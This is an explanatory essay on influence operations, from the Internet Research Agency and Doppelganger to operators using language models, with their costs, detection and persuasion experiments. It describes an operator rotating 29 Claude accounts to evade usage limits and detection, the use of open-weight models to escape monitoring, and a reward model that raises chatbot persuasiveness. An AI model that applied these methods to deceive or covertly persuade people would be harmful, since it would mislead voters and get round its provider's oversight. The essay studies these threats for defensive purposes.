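# Why AI-generated persuasion and manipulation may be harder to counter than earlier influence operations

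## What were earlier influence operations, and how were they countered?

An influence operation is an organised attempt to shift what a public believes or does while hiding who is behind it or what they want. The operators, the people or organisations that run it, rarely speak in their own name. They use personas, which are invented identities with a name, a picture and a history, such as a Texan mother or a local party branch. In recent years, operators have also been able to use language models, AI systems that can write text and hold a conversation for much less than a room of paid writers costs. Many people worry that this will make influence operations harder to counter. To judge whether it will, we need to know how older operations worked and what let investigators catch them.

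Persuasion means changing a belief, attitude or action through communication, by fair or unfair means. Manipulation is persuasion that works by deceiving people or bypassing their judgement. It can deceive people even when every statement is true. For example, a page that posts only real crimes by members of one ethnic group can badly mislead readers about how common such crimes are, because they cannot see what the page left out, or why. Something similar happened in 2016, when Russia's military intelligence service, the GRU, released material it had hacked. The US Senate Intelligence Committee's *Russian Active Measures Campaigns and Interference in the 2016 U.S. Election* treats those releases as one of the main ways Russia attacked that year's presidential election. Fact-checkers have nothing to correct in a genuine document, but the operator has still chosen which documents to release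 and when, and has hidden its own part in the choice.

### The Internet Research Agency and Doppelganger

The Internet Research Agency, a St Petersburg company registered in 2013, is one of the best-documented influence operators from before generative AI. Yevgeny Prigozhin, a businessman with close ties to the Kremlin, funded it. Former employees described the work to reporters, and the Senate Intelligence Committee collected their accounts. In 2015 an estimated 400 people worked 12-hour shifts in nearly 40 rooms. One of them, Ludmila Savchuk, had a quota of five political posts, ten non-political posts and 150 to 200 comments on colleagues' posts. Managers penalised anyone who missed the quota or recycled old posts. Each morning they handed out the opinions of the day, and the staff mixed these with posts about cakes and music so that each persona looked like an ordinary person who sometimes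 talked politics. The English-language writers earned the most, up to about $1,000 a month.

The US Department of Justice's February 2018 indictment, *United States of America v. Internet Research Agency LLC*, describes how the agency allegedly hid its identity. Staff worked day and night shifts to match American time zones and kept lists of American holidays. They connected through servers in the United States and opened PayPal accounts with real people's stolen social security numbers. By July 2016, more than eighty of the agency's employees worked on the American audience.

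They produced over 61,500 Facebook posts, 116,000 Instagram posts and 10.4 million tweets, according to the Senate Intelligence Committee. Advertisements got most of the early press attention, but the agency spent only about $100,000 on them over two years. The wider project, which also covered Russia and other countries, had a budget of roughly $1.25 million a month. The committee concluded that the agency wanted to harm Hillary Clinton's chances and help Donald Trump's, but that most of the content was about race, immigration, guns and other subjects on which Americans already disagreed. One former employee said the goal "wasn't to turn the Americans toward Russia" but to set them against their own government. On 12 November 2016, according to the indictment, the agency organised one rally in New York for the president-elect and another against him.

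Doppelganger, a later Russian operation, sought credibility by copying real news sites and putting the copies at addresses that looked almost right, such as washingtonpost.pm (US Department of Justice, cited in Salina Post, 2024). *Doppelganger* (2024), from the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), describes other sites that the operators invented for audiences as narrow as agricultural workers in Texas. In September 2024 the Justice Department announced the seizure of 32 of the operation's domains and named three Russian companies behind it. By then Doppelganger was also using some AI-generated content, so it belongs partly to the newer period.

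### The defences, and what each relied on

Copied text was often the easiest sign of an influence operation to find. Writing takes labour, so operators reused text, and investigators could find supposedly unrelated accounts by searching for identical or templated wording. In a 2022 Carnegie Endowment collection of investigators' essays, three members of Twitter's integrity team treat duplicated text as weak evidence on its own, because sincere activists also paste slogans and organisers often coordinate in places the platform cannot monitor. In one campaign praising Chinese policy in Xinjiang, the team needed both the text and other account information to link the posts to earlier Chinese Communist Party activity. The Internet Research Agency penalised recycling, which shows that its managers wanted fresh text, but a quota of 150 comments a shift probably discouraged staff from writing it.

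Investigators could also trace operations through shared infrastructure. Accounts, servers and domains cost money and take time to set up, so operators buy them second-hand and reuse them. In the same Carnegie Endowment collection, Jacob Wallis of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute describes his team's work on 940 accounts that Twitter had linked to the Chinese government. Some had advertised Indonesian IT support or adult entertainment before switching, all at the same time, to posting in Chinese about the Hong Kong protests. Wallis's team inferred that someone had bought them on a market for used accounts.

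The same accounts claimed to be all over the world, but they posted during working hours in Beijing. A second set of 23,750 accounts, which Twitter shared with the team in 2020, followed the Beijing working week just as closely. Synchronised posting gives an operation away because its staff work office hours. An operator can avoid this by running a night shift, as the Internet Research Agency did, but that requires more staff.

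Once a platform has found the accounts, it can remove them. Removal sets an operation back when a persona has taken months to build a following. The Internet Research Agency's fake Tennessee Republican account on Twitter, for example, had more than 100,000 followers, and a replacement would have started with none. But according to the Senate Intelligence Committee, the agency's known accounts were not removed until the autumn of 2017, almost a year after the election, and its activity had increased in the meantime, by 238 per cent on Instagram. Removal also does much less damage to an operator with no following to lose. Doppelganger brought readers to its cloned sites through advertisements, influencers and social media accounts, so a new address worked about as well as the old one. DFRLab's *Doppelganger websites persist one month following US government seizures* (2024) reports twelve new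 sites connected to the seized domains.

Public attribution, or naming the operator, relied on the records that a large operation leaves when it employs people, rents offices and signs contracts. Researchers at Wallis's institute used tender documents to tie a company running propaganda channels on YouTube to the regional government of Xinjiang. The 2018 indictment named thirteen people and three companies. Exposure caused the agency's staff some trouble. One wrote to a relative that "the FBI busted our activity (not a joke)" and that she had been busy covering tracks. The effect of exposure on the audience is less clear. Attribution also takes time, and the Twitter team argue that a platform should not wait for it, because knowing how a campaign works helps more in stopping it than knowing who runs it.

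Fact-checking targets the message itself, and it works only when a claim is false, specific and stable enough to still be circulating when the correction appears. In the Carnegie Endowment collection, Harpre Ke of the Taiwanese group Doublethink Lab describes a claim well suited to it, that COVID-19 was a combination of SARS and AIDS. Fact-checkers debunked the claim, and researchers could search for its distinctive wording and trace it from a WeChat account in China to Facebook accounts in several countries, even after someone had changed the supposed source from doctors in Wuhan to doctors in Taiwan.

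Other operations were harder to counter. According to the Senate Intelligence Committee, Russian media put out several incompatible explanations within hours of the downing of Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 over Ukraine in 2014, including a CIA plot and a Ukrainian fighter jet. In 2016 a thirteen-year-old girl in Berlin admitted that she had invented a story of abduction and rape by migrants. The police said so publicly, but Russian state television kept promoting the story and protests followed. Much of the Internet Research Agency's material also made no factual claims to check. In October 2016, for example, one of its Instagram accounts told Black Americans that they would be better off not voting at all, which is advice that fact-checkers can't rate false.

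### Measuring how far an operation spreads

Investigators who uncover an operation want to know quickly whether it matters. In *The Breakout Scale* (2020), Ben Nimmo, who has tracked influence operations since 2014, proposed a six-step scale for judging this, borrowing the idea of numbered categories from the way forecasters grade storms. He expanded it with examples in the Carnegie Endowment collection. The scale takes into account how many platforms the content is on and how many communities see it, meaning groups of like-minded people who get their news from a common source.

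| Category | How far the content gets | Example |
|---|---|---|
| One | One platform, one community | Twitter bots that repeat a message and retweet only one another |
| Two | Several platforms but one community, or one platform but several communities | Secondary Infektion, a Russian operation that posted forgeries on over 300 platforms and forums, mostly to silence |
| Three | Several platforms, and several communities on each | The pro-Chinese operation Spamouflage in late 2020, when influencers in four places began to share it |
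| Four | Mainstream media report it uncritically | A 2017 *Los Angeles Times* article that embedded two Internet Research Agency tweets |
| Five | A celebrity or politician amplifies it | Jeremy Corbyn, then UK opposition leader, presenting trade documents that Secondary Infektion had planted online |
| Six | It causes a direct effect on policy or in the world, or poses a credible risk of one | Pakistan summoning the Swiss ambassador over an event that the Indian Chronicles operation had run |

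Each episode of a long operation gets its own category. Secondary Infektion was almost always in Category Two, but it reached Category Five once, a few weeks before a British general election. The category also affects the response. Nimmo suggests quietly watching operations in Categories One and Two, and telling the platforms but not yet the public about one in Category Three, because press coverage might move it into Category Four.

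Nimmo states that the scale measures potential impact. Content fails if nobody sees it, but it may also fail when many people do. EU DisinfoLab's *Decoding disinformation impact frameworks and indicators* compares several frameworks and finds that they use different terms for impact. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* (2026) argues that Nimmo's scale suits operations that seek to go viral but misses those that build relationships inside a community, which don't need wide exposure.

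### Measuring whether anyone changed their mind

An attitude shift is the change in agreement after a message, compared with people who did not get the message. Researchers report it either as the average movement in points on a scale from 0 to 100, or as the percentage of people who change sides by crossing the midpoint. Which of two shifts is larger can depend on the measure. If 1,000 people all move from 30 to 35, the average shift is five points and nobody has changed sides. If 100 of them move from 45 to 55 and the rest don't move, the average shift is only one point, but a tenth of the group has changed sides.

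Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023), in *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter*, applied both measures to the 2016 operation. They surveyed 1,496 Americans who had agreed to share their Twitter account names, first in April 2016 and again just before the election, and afterwards asked how they had voted. The researchers also collected every post from the accounts these people followed over eight months, some 1.2 billion posts, and picked out those from accounts that Twitter had identified as the agency's. This let them test whether people with more Russian posts in their feeds had changed their answers more than people with fewer.

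Exposure was highly concentrated. One per cent of the panel accounted for 70 per cent of all exposures to the Russian accounts, and ten per cent accounted for 98 per cent. For ordinary news media, the top one per cent accounted for 24 per cent. Strong Republicans had about nine times as many Russian posts in their feeds as Democrats or independents did, so the agency mostly reached people who already favoured its candidate. In the last month of the campaign, the average respondent's feed contained about four posts a day from the Russian accounts, compared with 35 from politicians and 106 from national news media.

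Eady and colleagues found no meaningful relationship between exposure and changes in attitudes. The estimates were close to zero for general ideology and for eight policy issues, each measured on a 0–100 scale. For voting, their model estimated a shift of 0.18 percentage points away from Trump, with a 90 per cent interval from 1.15 points away from him to 0.78 points towards him. The 0.78 figure is close to Trump's 0.77-point winning margin in Wisconsin, but it applies only to Twitter users, who were about a fifth of American adults, and would be a fraction of that size across the whole electorate.

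This is good evidence that the Twitter campaign did not swing many voters, but weaker evidence about influence operations in general. Exposure to the Russian posts was not random, so the people who saw many of them may have differed from the rest in ways the survey did not capture. The researchers could see what was in a feed but not what anyone read. They also relied on Twitter's list, which leaves out any account that Twitter never caught. The estimates depend heavily on the most exposed one per cent of the 1,496 respondents, about fifteen people, and on the few dozen next most exposed. An effect confined to a small group, such as the Black voters whom the agency urged to stay at home, would barely change the average for the whole panel, and a shift that came in June and faded by October would not show up at all.

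The study also covers only one platform. It leaves out the hacked documents, Instagram, and Facebook, where a single agency page, "Blacktivist", drew 11.2 million engagements. Eady and colleagues raise the possibility that the campaign's largest effect was to weaken Americans' trust in the election by convincing them that the interference had worked.

The agency's operation could score near the top of the Breakout Scale for spread, even though the survey, the best available study, found no sign that it changed anyone's vote. Nimmo's own example of a Category Six risk is an operation that calls two hostile groups to protest at the same time and place, which is close to what the agency did in New York.

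### Reach, shift and duration

An influence operation's total effect depends on how many people it reaches, how far it moves each of them, how long the shift lasts, and how much of the effect defences remove. If the shifts last equally long, moving 10,000 people by five points has less total effect than moving a million people by a tenth of a point. The Internet Research Agency had a fair amount of reach, though it was badly distributed, and the Twitter evidence suggests that it moved people very little.

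Three things can reduce an influence operation's effect. Detection limits its reach, because a platform can delete the accounts it finds. Rebuttal, which includes fact-checking, tries to reverse the shift in people's views or shorten how long it lasts. Resistance comes from the audience, whose views shift less when they doubt a message, ignore it or already hold a firm view.

The claim that AI-generated persuasion is "harder to counter" is about how well people can detect, rebut and resist it. This is separate from whether it is more effective. A persona that wins the trust of forty people in a private chat group may escape every method described above and still change nothing outside the group. A president's televised speech can influence far more people, but opponents can answer it the same evening.

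## How far does AI lower the cost of an influence operation?

An influence operation has to pay for writing, translation, images and video, personas, planning and staff management, accounts, and distribution to an audience. AI makes most of these much cheaper, but it reduces the price of accounts only a little and the cost of distribution even less. How much an operator saves therefore depends on which costs were large before AI.

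### The cost of one usable text

A post by a human writer costs the writer's hourly pay divided by the number of posts written in an hour. When a language model writes the drafts, somebody usually still reads them and throws some away. The cost of one usable text is then:

(cost of generating a draft + cost of a person reviewing it) ÷ share of drafts that are usable

Suppose a writer earns $5 an hour and writes 10 posts an hour, so each post costs $0.50. A reviewer on the same pay checks 100 AI-generated drafts an hour, at $0.05 each, and keeps half of them, so each usable post costs about $0.10. The fee for running the model is too small to change that figure.

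*A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations* (Musser, 2023) estimates how much a language model could save a propaganda campaign, using journalists' reports on Russian operators. Their pay ranged from $1.41 to $9.53 an hour and their output from 5 to 25 posts an hour, which put the average cost of a human-written post at $0.44. Musser assumed that people could review drafts two to ten times as fast as they could write posts. A model would then start to save money once about a quarter of its drafts were usable. If three-quarters were usable, it would save about $3 million over a campaign of 10 million tweets, or two-thirds of the cost of writing them. The 95 per cent interval for that saving is wide, from $430,000 to $9.4 million, partly because the pay and output figures come from a handful of news reports and job advertisements.

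Even in 2023, a quarter was an easy threshold to meet. In an earlier experiment that Musser cites, 16 of 18 propaganda articles by GPT-3, a model from 2020, argued the point the researchers had asked for.

Most of the remaining cost is the reviewer's pay. If the operator in the illustration drops the review, a usable post costs about half a cent at the prices Musser recorded for GPT-4, a hundredth of what the writer charged. But the operator then also publishes the unusable half of the drafts. That may not matter to an operator who only wants to drown out other people's posts, but it probably will to one who has spent months building a persona.

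AI companies could cancel out the saving by monitoring their users and banning propagandists if they controlled every good model, but an operator can switch to an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run without the developer seeing how it is used. Musser estimated that if such a model was 90 per cent as reliable as the monitored one, even ideal monitoring would add less than $250,000 to the cost of a 10-million-tweet campaign.

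### What DCWeekly gained from a language model

DCWeekly, a pro-Russian website posing as an American news outlet, offers a rare chance to compare a real operation before and after it adopted AI. *Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) analysed 22,889 of its articles, published between April and November 2023. Until 20 September, the site's operators copied articles, mostly from the Russian state broadcaster RT and the Gateway Pundit, a hyperpartisan American site, and often replaced the source's name with their own. After that, they used a language model to rewrite articles from Fox News and Russian state media, with instructions about the slant. They evidently didn't read everything before publishing, because some articles appeared with the model's notes attached, including one that the article was "presented in accordance with the provided context, which favors Republicans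 and Trump".

After the site began using AI, it published 2.4 times as many articles a day. Wack and colleagues used the site's busier earlier months as the baseline because output had fallen in the two months before the change, and including those months would have overstated AI's effect.

Articles also mixed more topics. Their average score on a measure of topic diversity rose from 0.29 to 0.45, and guns and crime featured more, even after the researchers allowed for coverage of the wars in Ukraine and Israel. Because the score measures the mix of topics within a single article, the wider range of sources is better evidence that the site as a whole became more varied.

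The researchers tested persuasiveness by surveying 880 American adults, using twenty of the site's articles about the war in Ukraine, ten from each period. Both sets made readers more likely to agree with the articles' main claims. Although the operators had increased their output between the two periods, the two sets did not differ significantly in persuasiveness, and readers found the site equally credible in both.

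This saving differs somewhat from the one Musser's formula describes. Copying an article costs almost nothing, so the operators can't have saved much on writers. The model let them publish text that a search would not match to its source, and it let them use mainstream articles by changing their slant. Wack and colleagues don't know what the site cost to run, and they can't rule out that something else about the operation changed at the same time.

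Most of these articles were probably background. The site's main purpose was to pass off more than a dozen invented stories, largely about Ukrainian corruption, and it needed a steady flow of ordinary news to look like a real outlet. AI made it cheap to produce that news and to replace the site. After the BBC and researchers at Clemson University exposed DCWeekly in December 2023, several similar sites appeared within months, posing as news outlets from other American cities.

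### One person in place of a staff

The Internet Research Agency paid a premium for English-language writers. Language models have largely removed that premium, because an operator can now write instructions in one language and publish in another. They can also produce most of the material for a persona. In *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations* (2025), Williams, Burke-Moore and colleagues asked 13 models for each kind of text that an operation aimed at British voters would use: a false news article, biographies for the accounts that share it, their posts, and replies to those posts. Most of the models broadly complied. No costing comparable to Musser's exists for images and video, but operators now routinely generate profile photographs, and some generate presenters who speak.

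Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a case in which one person used AI for nearly all of this work. The operator, based in the Gaibandha district of Bangladesh, rotated through 29 accounts on Claude, the company's AI model, to get round usage limits and avoid detection. A program requested invented news in Bengali in fixed batches of headlines, full stories and descriptions for an image generator. Other software turned the results into narrated videos and scheduled their release far in advance. The stories supported the Awami League, which had been out of power since the 2024 uprising, and targeted rural supporters with limited literacy. "No one knows the news is fake," the operator wrote. Anthropic found no evidence that the party directed or paid for the operation, or that the videos reached people beyond the channels that carried them.

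The operator in Gaibandha produced at least 1,500 headlines and 300 invented stories. That is not an enormous amount of text. An Internet Research Agency employee with a quota of 15 posts a shift would have written 1,500 posts in 100 shifts, as well as comments. But the operator also illustrated, narrated, edited the videos and scheduled the posts, work that would once have taken several people.

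Several of the operations that Anthropic found also used AI for planning and office work. In the Central African Republic, a Russian-speaking operator working through a local radio station used Claude to write employment contracts that demanded loyalty to the country's president and to Russia. The operator also had it draft job descriptions and a three-strike dismissal procedure, score the staff's articles, and recommend whom to keep or fire. People working for three Iranian state propaganda institutions used Claude for campaign plans, operating manuals, personas and lists of targets.

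Anthropic judges that such work would otherwise have needed a fully staffed office. This is plausible, but the company does not compare it with the work of a human office, and it chose its most notable cases rather than typical ones.

Some operations still use large staffs. One of the Iranian operations relied on dozens of activists to repackage security-service material. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a Chinese operation that ran AI models on its own equipment but still employed at least hundreds of people. Musser suggested that one reason may be that a government department has little incentive to cut staff when its standing depends on its headcount. AI may therefore make the most difference to people who could never have afforded a staff.

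### Influence sold as a service

Private firms sold influence operations long before they had language models. Musser cites public contracts suggesting that governments paid such firms at least $60 million between January 2019 and November 2020. AI lets a small firm offer far more, because once it has built a system for producing content, serving a new client mostly requires new instructions.

Anthropic traced one operation to LKM Company, a French digital advertising agency. The operation ran about 70 fake news sites, each with a matching account on X, and more than 250 other accounts that commented on the articles. The sites published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages. Some were the same story rewritten with opposite political slants for different audiences, and the network changed sides according to who was paying. Anthropic could not confirm who the clients were. Most of the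 articles it identified drew little visible response.

Another operation, which Anthropic links to an Istanbul technology company, sold a platform for manipulating elections in Malaysia. The platform combined voter records and census data for all 222 parliamentary constituencies with about a thousand fake accounts and an invented news site. Its makers sought a contract with Malaysia's communications regulator, apparently without success.

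The business can also be very small. In Kenya, a single marketer had Claude write political tweets in batches of 50, told it to make them look spontaneous, and used the same template to promote shops.

### Accounts and audiences

An operator needs accounts to post the text. Platforms often ask new users to confirm a phone number by text message, but sellers offer throwaway numbers that get around the check. Researchers at the University of Cambridge track their prices daily across more than 500 platforms. Confirming an account costs an average of eight US cents on Facebook, ten on X and Instagram, and eleven on TikTok, according to Bluewin's *What does a bot army cost?* Jon Roozenbeek, one of the researchers, told The Jerusalem Post that the costs are "absolutely trivial." At ten cents each, the thousand fake accounts on the Malaysian platform would have cost $100 to confirm.

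These prices have little to do with AI, and they cover only the first step. Musser points out that running a large network of accounts often costs more than writing for it. The operator must make each account look as if a real person has been using it, and replace it when the social media company removes it. Software can do some of this work, and the Malaysian platform had a system for ageing accounts before using them. But social media companies can still make a network expensive to run by removing its accounts. According to an internal status report that OpenAI saw, the Chinese operation lost almost 200 accounts within days of starting a campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi.

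Finding an audience is harder than generating text. OpenAI traced six tweets, each posted by a different X account, to a single prompt from a user linked to Rybar, a pro-Russian media network. A tweet from an account with over 600,000 followers got more than 150,000 views, while one from an account with 827 followers got 57. OpenAI concluded that the number of followers probably made the difference.

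Operators can buy the appearance of an audience cheaply. The Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index, a price tracker, cites a NATO-affiliated research centre's finding that €10 buys 90,000 fake views, 10,000 likes or 200 comments. Fake views may fool a client or a platform's ranking system, but they don't persuade anyone directly.

Reaching real people takes a budget closer to that of earlier operations. The same Rybar-linked user asked ChatGPT for help with proposals for influence campaigns in Africa. One included a network of local agents and large public events, and the most ambitious project had an estimated budget of up to $600,000 a year. AI can edit such a proposal for almost no money, but it can't do much to lower the cost of the agents and events.

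### The cost of a persuaded voter

Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, tried to combine the cost of reaching people and the chance of persuading them into a single figure, the cost per persuaded voter. In their framework, a person has to receive a message and then accept it. The figure is therefore the cost of getting one person to receive the message divided by the chance that it changes that person's mind.

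For the first step, the researchers paid for real advertisements inviting people to talk to a chatbot and counted how many did. They also calculated the cost of recruiting people through Prolific, a website where people take surveys for money. For comparison, they estimated the cost of showing a campaign video as a YouTube advertisement that viewers can't skip. For the second step, they ran survey experiments in which a chatbot and human-made campaign videos were about equally persuasive. In the first experiment, support for letting undocumented immigrants pay the lower, in-state rate of college tuition was still about 5 percentage points higher a month later.

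| Method | Cost of one viewing or conversation | Assumed lasting effect, in percentage points | Cost per persuaded voter | Possible scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube advertisement | $0.05 | 0.05 | $100 | 21,000 voters from a month-long campaign |
| Chatbot, through advertisements on Meta's platforms | $3.68 | 5 | $74 | No estimate |
| Chatbot, through Meta advertisements offering $1 | $2.64 | 5 | $53 | 57,000 voters if half of American adults saw the advertisement |
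| Chatbot, through Prolific | $2.39 | 5 | $48 | 5,500 voters from Prolific's entire American membership |

Running the AI cost only about five cents of the $3.68. If the model had been free, the cost per persuaded voter would have fallen from $74 to $73. Nearly all the money went on finding people willing to talk. Of the 8,253 people who saw the advertisement offering a dollar, only 73 sent the chatbot at least two messages.

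The chatbot is cheaper than the YouTube advertisement in the table, but this depends on how much of the advertisement's effect is assumed to survive outside an experiment. People in an experiment have to watch the video, whereas people at home may look away, so Chen and colleagues asked 12 experts how much of the effect would remain in real life. The median answer was 14 per cent, but the researchers used the lowest, 1 per cent, because field studies of campaigning usually find very small effects and experts tend to overestimate persuasion. They did not reduce the chatbot's effect at all, although they acknowledge that this may favour it. With the median answer, the advertisement would cost about $7 per persuaded voter, roughly a seventh to a tenth of the chatbot's cost. Chen and colleagues concluded that chatbots did not yet have much more potential for mass persuasion than existing methods.

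*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found that newer models outperformed campaign advertisements in experiments from late 2025. If the lasting effect of a conversation were 50% larger, the chatbot's cost per voter would fall by a third, to between $32 and $49. Advertisements would still be cheaper by the median expert's estimate, and the operator would still have to find people willing to talk to the chatbot.

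The framework applies best to a campaign that openly invites people to chat. An influence operation can also join existing conversations, and Chen and colleagues note that flooding social media with AI content might be cheaper. Another option is to exploit someone else's audience. In one case that Anthropic links to the MEK, an Iranian opposition group in exile, operators cloned a real activist's Telegram account and had Claude learn his style from about 8,400 of his posts. They then held political conversations with his contacts, who, as far as Anthropic knows, were unaware that they were talking to an AI-assisted account. The operators did not need to advertise, because the activist's contacts already knew and trusted him.

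Some operators already have an audience. The radio station in the Central African Republic broadcasts daily on FM, and the Russian state media staff who used Claude for scripts and captions could air or post them the same day. Cheaper writing helps operators like these most, because they have already paid for the expensive part, which is building an audience.

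## How well does AI persuade, compared with people and advertisements?

When AI only wrote articles and posts, it persuaded readers about as well as human propagandists did. The survey that used DCWeekly's articles found no significant difference in persuasiveness between the AI-written articles and the site's earlier ones, and an earlier experiment with a much weaker model found nearly the same result.

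Goldstein, Chao and colleagues (2024), in *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?*, took six articles that journalists or researchers had exposed as covert propaganda, probably from Iran or Russia. They had GPT-3 write three new articles on each topic, giving it a sentence or two stating the original's main point and some unrelated propaganda to imitate. In December 2021 they asked 8,221 Americans whether they agreed with the articles' main claims, such as that Saudi Arabia had committed to help pay for the wall on the US–Mexico border.

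Among people who had not read an article on the topic, 24.4 per cent agreed with the claim, compared with 47.4 per cent of those who read the real propaganda and 43.5 per cent of those who read GPT-3's versions. Without the two GPT-3 articles that missed the intended point, agreement rose to 45.6 per cent, which was statistically indistinguishable from the figure for the real propaganda. Rewriting the prompts in fluent English had a similar effect. When the researchers did that and also kept only the best article on each topic, agreement reached 52.7 per cent, higher than for the real propaganda. But they used the survey results to pick the best articles, some of which probably scored well by luck. An operator would have to run a survey too, or guess which articles were best.

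The near-doubling of agreement is weaker evidence of persuasion than it seems, because few readers can have had a firm opinion about Saudi money and the border wall, and they answered just after reading an article that made the claim. The comparison between the human and the AI is more useful, and it is consistent with other evidence on older AI systems. *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?* reports that Huang and Wang pooled 121 experiments and found no difference between AI and human communicators in how much they changed attitudes or behaviour.

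### From articles to conversations

Unlike an article, a chatbot can reply to every objection a reader raises. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) measured how much difference this makes and what else affects a model's persuasiveness. Its three experiments involved 76,977 adults in the UK, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it for an average of nine minutes with a model instructed to argue for it, and then rated it again. The researchers compared the final ratings with those of people who had not had a persuasive conversation.

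Some participants instead read a 200-word message by the same model. A message from GPT-4o moved people by 6.1 points, and a conversation with it moved them by 2.9 points more than the message did. For GPT-4.5, the message moved people by 6.9 points and the conversation by 3.6 points more. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, had found no clear advantage for interactive messages over a generic one in two American studies. Hackenburg and colleagues' result probably deserves more weight, because their far larger sample makes it easier to detect a difference of about three points.

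Larger models were also more persuasive, with the shift growing by about 1.6 points for every tenfold increase in the computing power used for training. Among commercial models, though, size was a poor predictor of persuasiveness. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, although the two were probably the same size. That gap is larger than the 3.2 points the researchers estimated a hundredfold increase in computing power would add. It presumably came from post-training, the further training that shapes how a finished model behaves.

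The researchers then tried their own post-training. Training open-weight models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from the first experiment barely made them more persuasive. A reward model, a second AI model that predicts how far each possible reply will shift the other person's view, worked better. At every turn the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest predicted shift. This added 2.3 points to the open-weight models' 7.3. Commercial models gained only 0.6 points, perhaps because their drafts were similar, which gave the reward model less to choose from.

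Hackenburg and colleagues report that the gain was enough for a small model to catch up with a large one. Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight model small enough to run on a laptop, went from about 6 points to about 9, which made it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. An operator who ran such a model to avoid monitoring would still need a reward model. The researchers made theirs by training a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations in which they had measured how much each person's view changed. Operators do not normally have such data, and would have to pay thousands of people to take part in experiments or obtain someone else's results.

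Changing the instructions costs nothing and helped about as much. The plain instruction "Be as persuasive as you can" produced a shift of 8.3 points, while an instruction to present facts and evidence produced 10.6. Two techniques that human campaigners value, appealing to the other person's moral values and listening to their experiences without judgement, did worse than the plain instruction. Giving the model information about the participant added less than half a point. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that combining the most effective settings produces an average shift of 15.9 points, and 26.1 points among people who disagreed at the start.

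### Compared with advertisements

Views on a policy may be easier to change than views on a presidential candidate. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (*Nature*, December 2025), Lin and colleagues tested chatbots on voters before three national elections. About two months before the 2024 US election, more than 2,300 Americans exchanged messages with a chatbot that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. According to Waldron's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (2026), the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and the pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him.

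The American conversations rarely changed how anyone planned to vote. In Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, the political scientist Lisa Argyle explains that the conversations made people feel warmer towards the opposing candidate but didn't change their view of their own candidate.

The effects were much larger among 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles before their countries' 2025 elections, at about 10 points for voters on the opposing side. David Rand, a senior author of both the *Nature* and *Science* papers, says in The Star's *Studies* (2025) that roughly one in ten respondents in the two countries switched their vote. The American result may be smaller because most voters had already heard a lot about Trump and had made up their minds. Earlier campaign experiments cited by Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that voters are easier to persuade about candidates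 they know less about.

Political advertising is easy to outperform because it has little effect on vote choice. Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, put its realistic effect at less than one percentage point. Waldron describes the shift AI produced among Trump voters as roughly four times that of advertisements in the 2016 and 2020 elections. But Chen and colleagues, in their 2026 benchmark of newer models, object that this comparison is unreliable because the advertisements were tested in different experiments with different audiences.

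In a more direct comparison in August 2025, they randomly assigned Americans to a chatbot, a campaign video of 30 to 60 seconds or an unrelated video. Compared with the unrelated video, the chatbots raised the share of people supporting in-state college tuition for undocumented immigrants by 20.3 percentage points, and the campaign video raised it by 13.5. On whether to raise the minimum wage, chatbots arguing against the increase had an effect of 13.6 points. A technical fault had replaced the video on that issue with a blank page, so the researchers estimated its effect at 5.9 points by taking a figure from an earlier experiment and adjusting it for differences between the two groups of participants.

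These figures measure how many people became supporters, so they aren't comparable with the average shifts on a 0–100 scale. People also spent far more time with the chatbot than with the video. The chatbot typically wrote about 600 words over seven exchanges, while the video was over within a minute. An advertiser could show the video several times in the time that one conversation takes. The researchers asked for people's views immediately after the chat or video, so the experiment cannot show whether the chatbot's lead lasts.

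### Compared with skilled people

Most campaign advertisements have small effects, and a good human talker may do much better. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, therefore compared AI with people who had a record of persuading others. In four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, 6,923 people took part in 18,978 text conversations. Like someone who meets an influence operator's persona, they were not told whether they were talking to a person or a machine. The first three experiments covered ten British policy questions and offered prizes of up to £1,000 to all but the ordinary participants.

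| Persuader | Preparation | Attitude shift, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary Prolific users | None | 4.7 |
| 19 professional canvassers | A week's notice of the issues | 6.9 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants | The tournament, and four days' notice | 7.2 |
| 56 elite debaters, including four world champions | About eight hours of paid research, on issues they had chosen | 8.3 |
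| 43 of the same debaters, after coaching | Another eight hours with a coaching tool | 9.7 |
| AI | An instruction to use facts and evidence | About 13 |

The coaching tool let the debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them, see which of their own conversations had worked, and read what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards they wrote longer messages and made about 50 per cent more claims, but their improvement in persuasiveness was too small to distinguish from chance. Before the canvassers joined, the experiments had included 275 human persuaders on these issues, and none had an estimated effect above the AI's average. Among people who initially opposed the persuader's position, 48 per cent ended up supporting it when the persuader was the AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent across the groups of human persuaders.

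The AI lost its lead when the researchers held it to roughly the debaters' message length and speed. The debaters wrote about 54 words per message and took a minute and a half over each, while the unrestricted AI wrote 294 words in under a second. Under the limits, the estimated difference between the AI and the coached debaters was 0.0 points, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.7 points in the humans' favour to 1.6 in the AI's.

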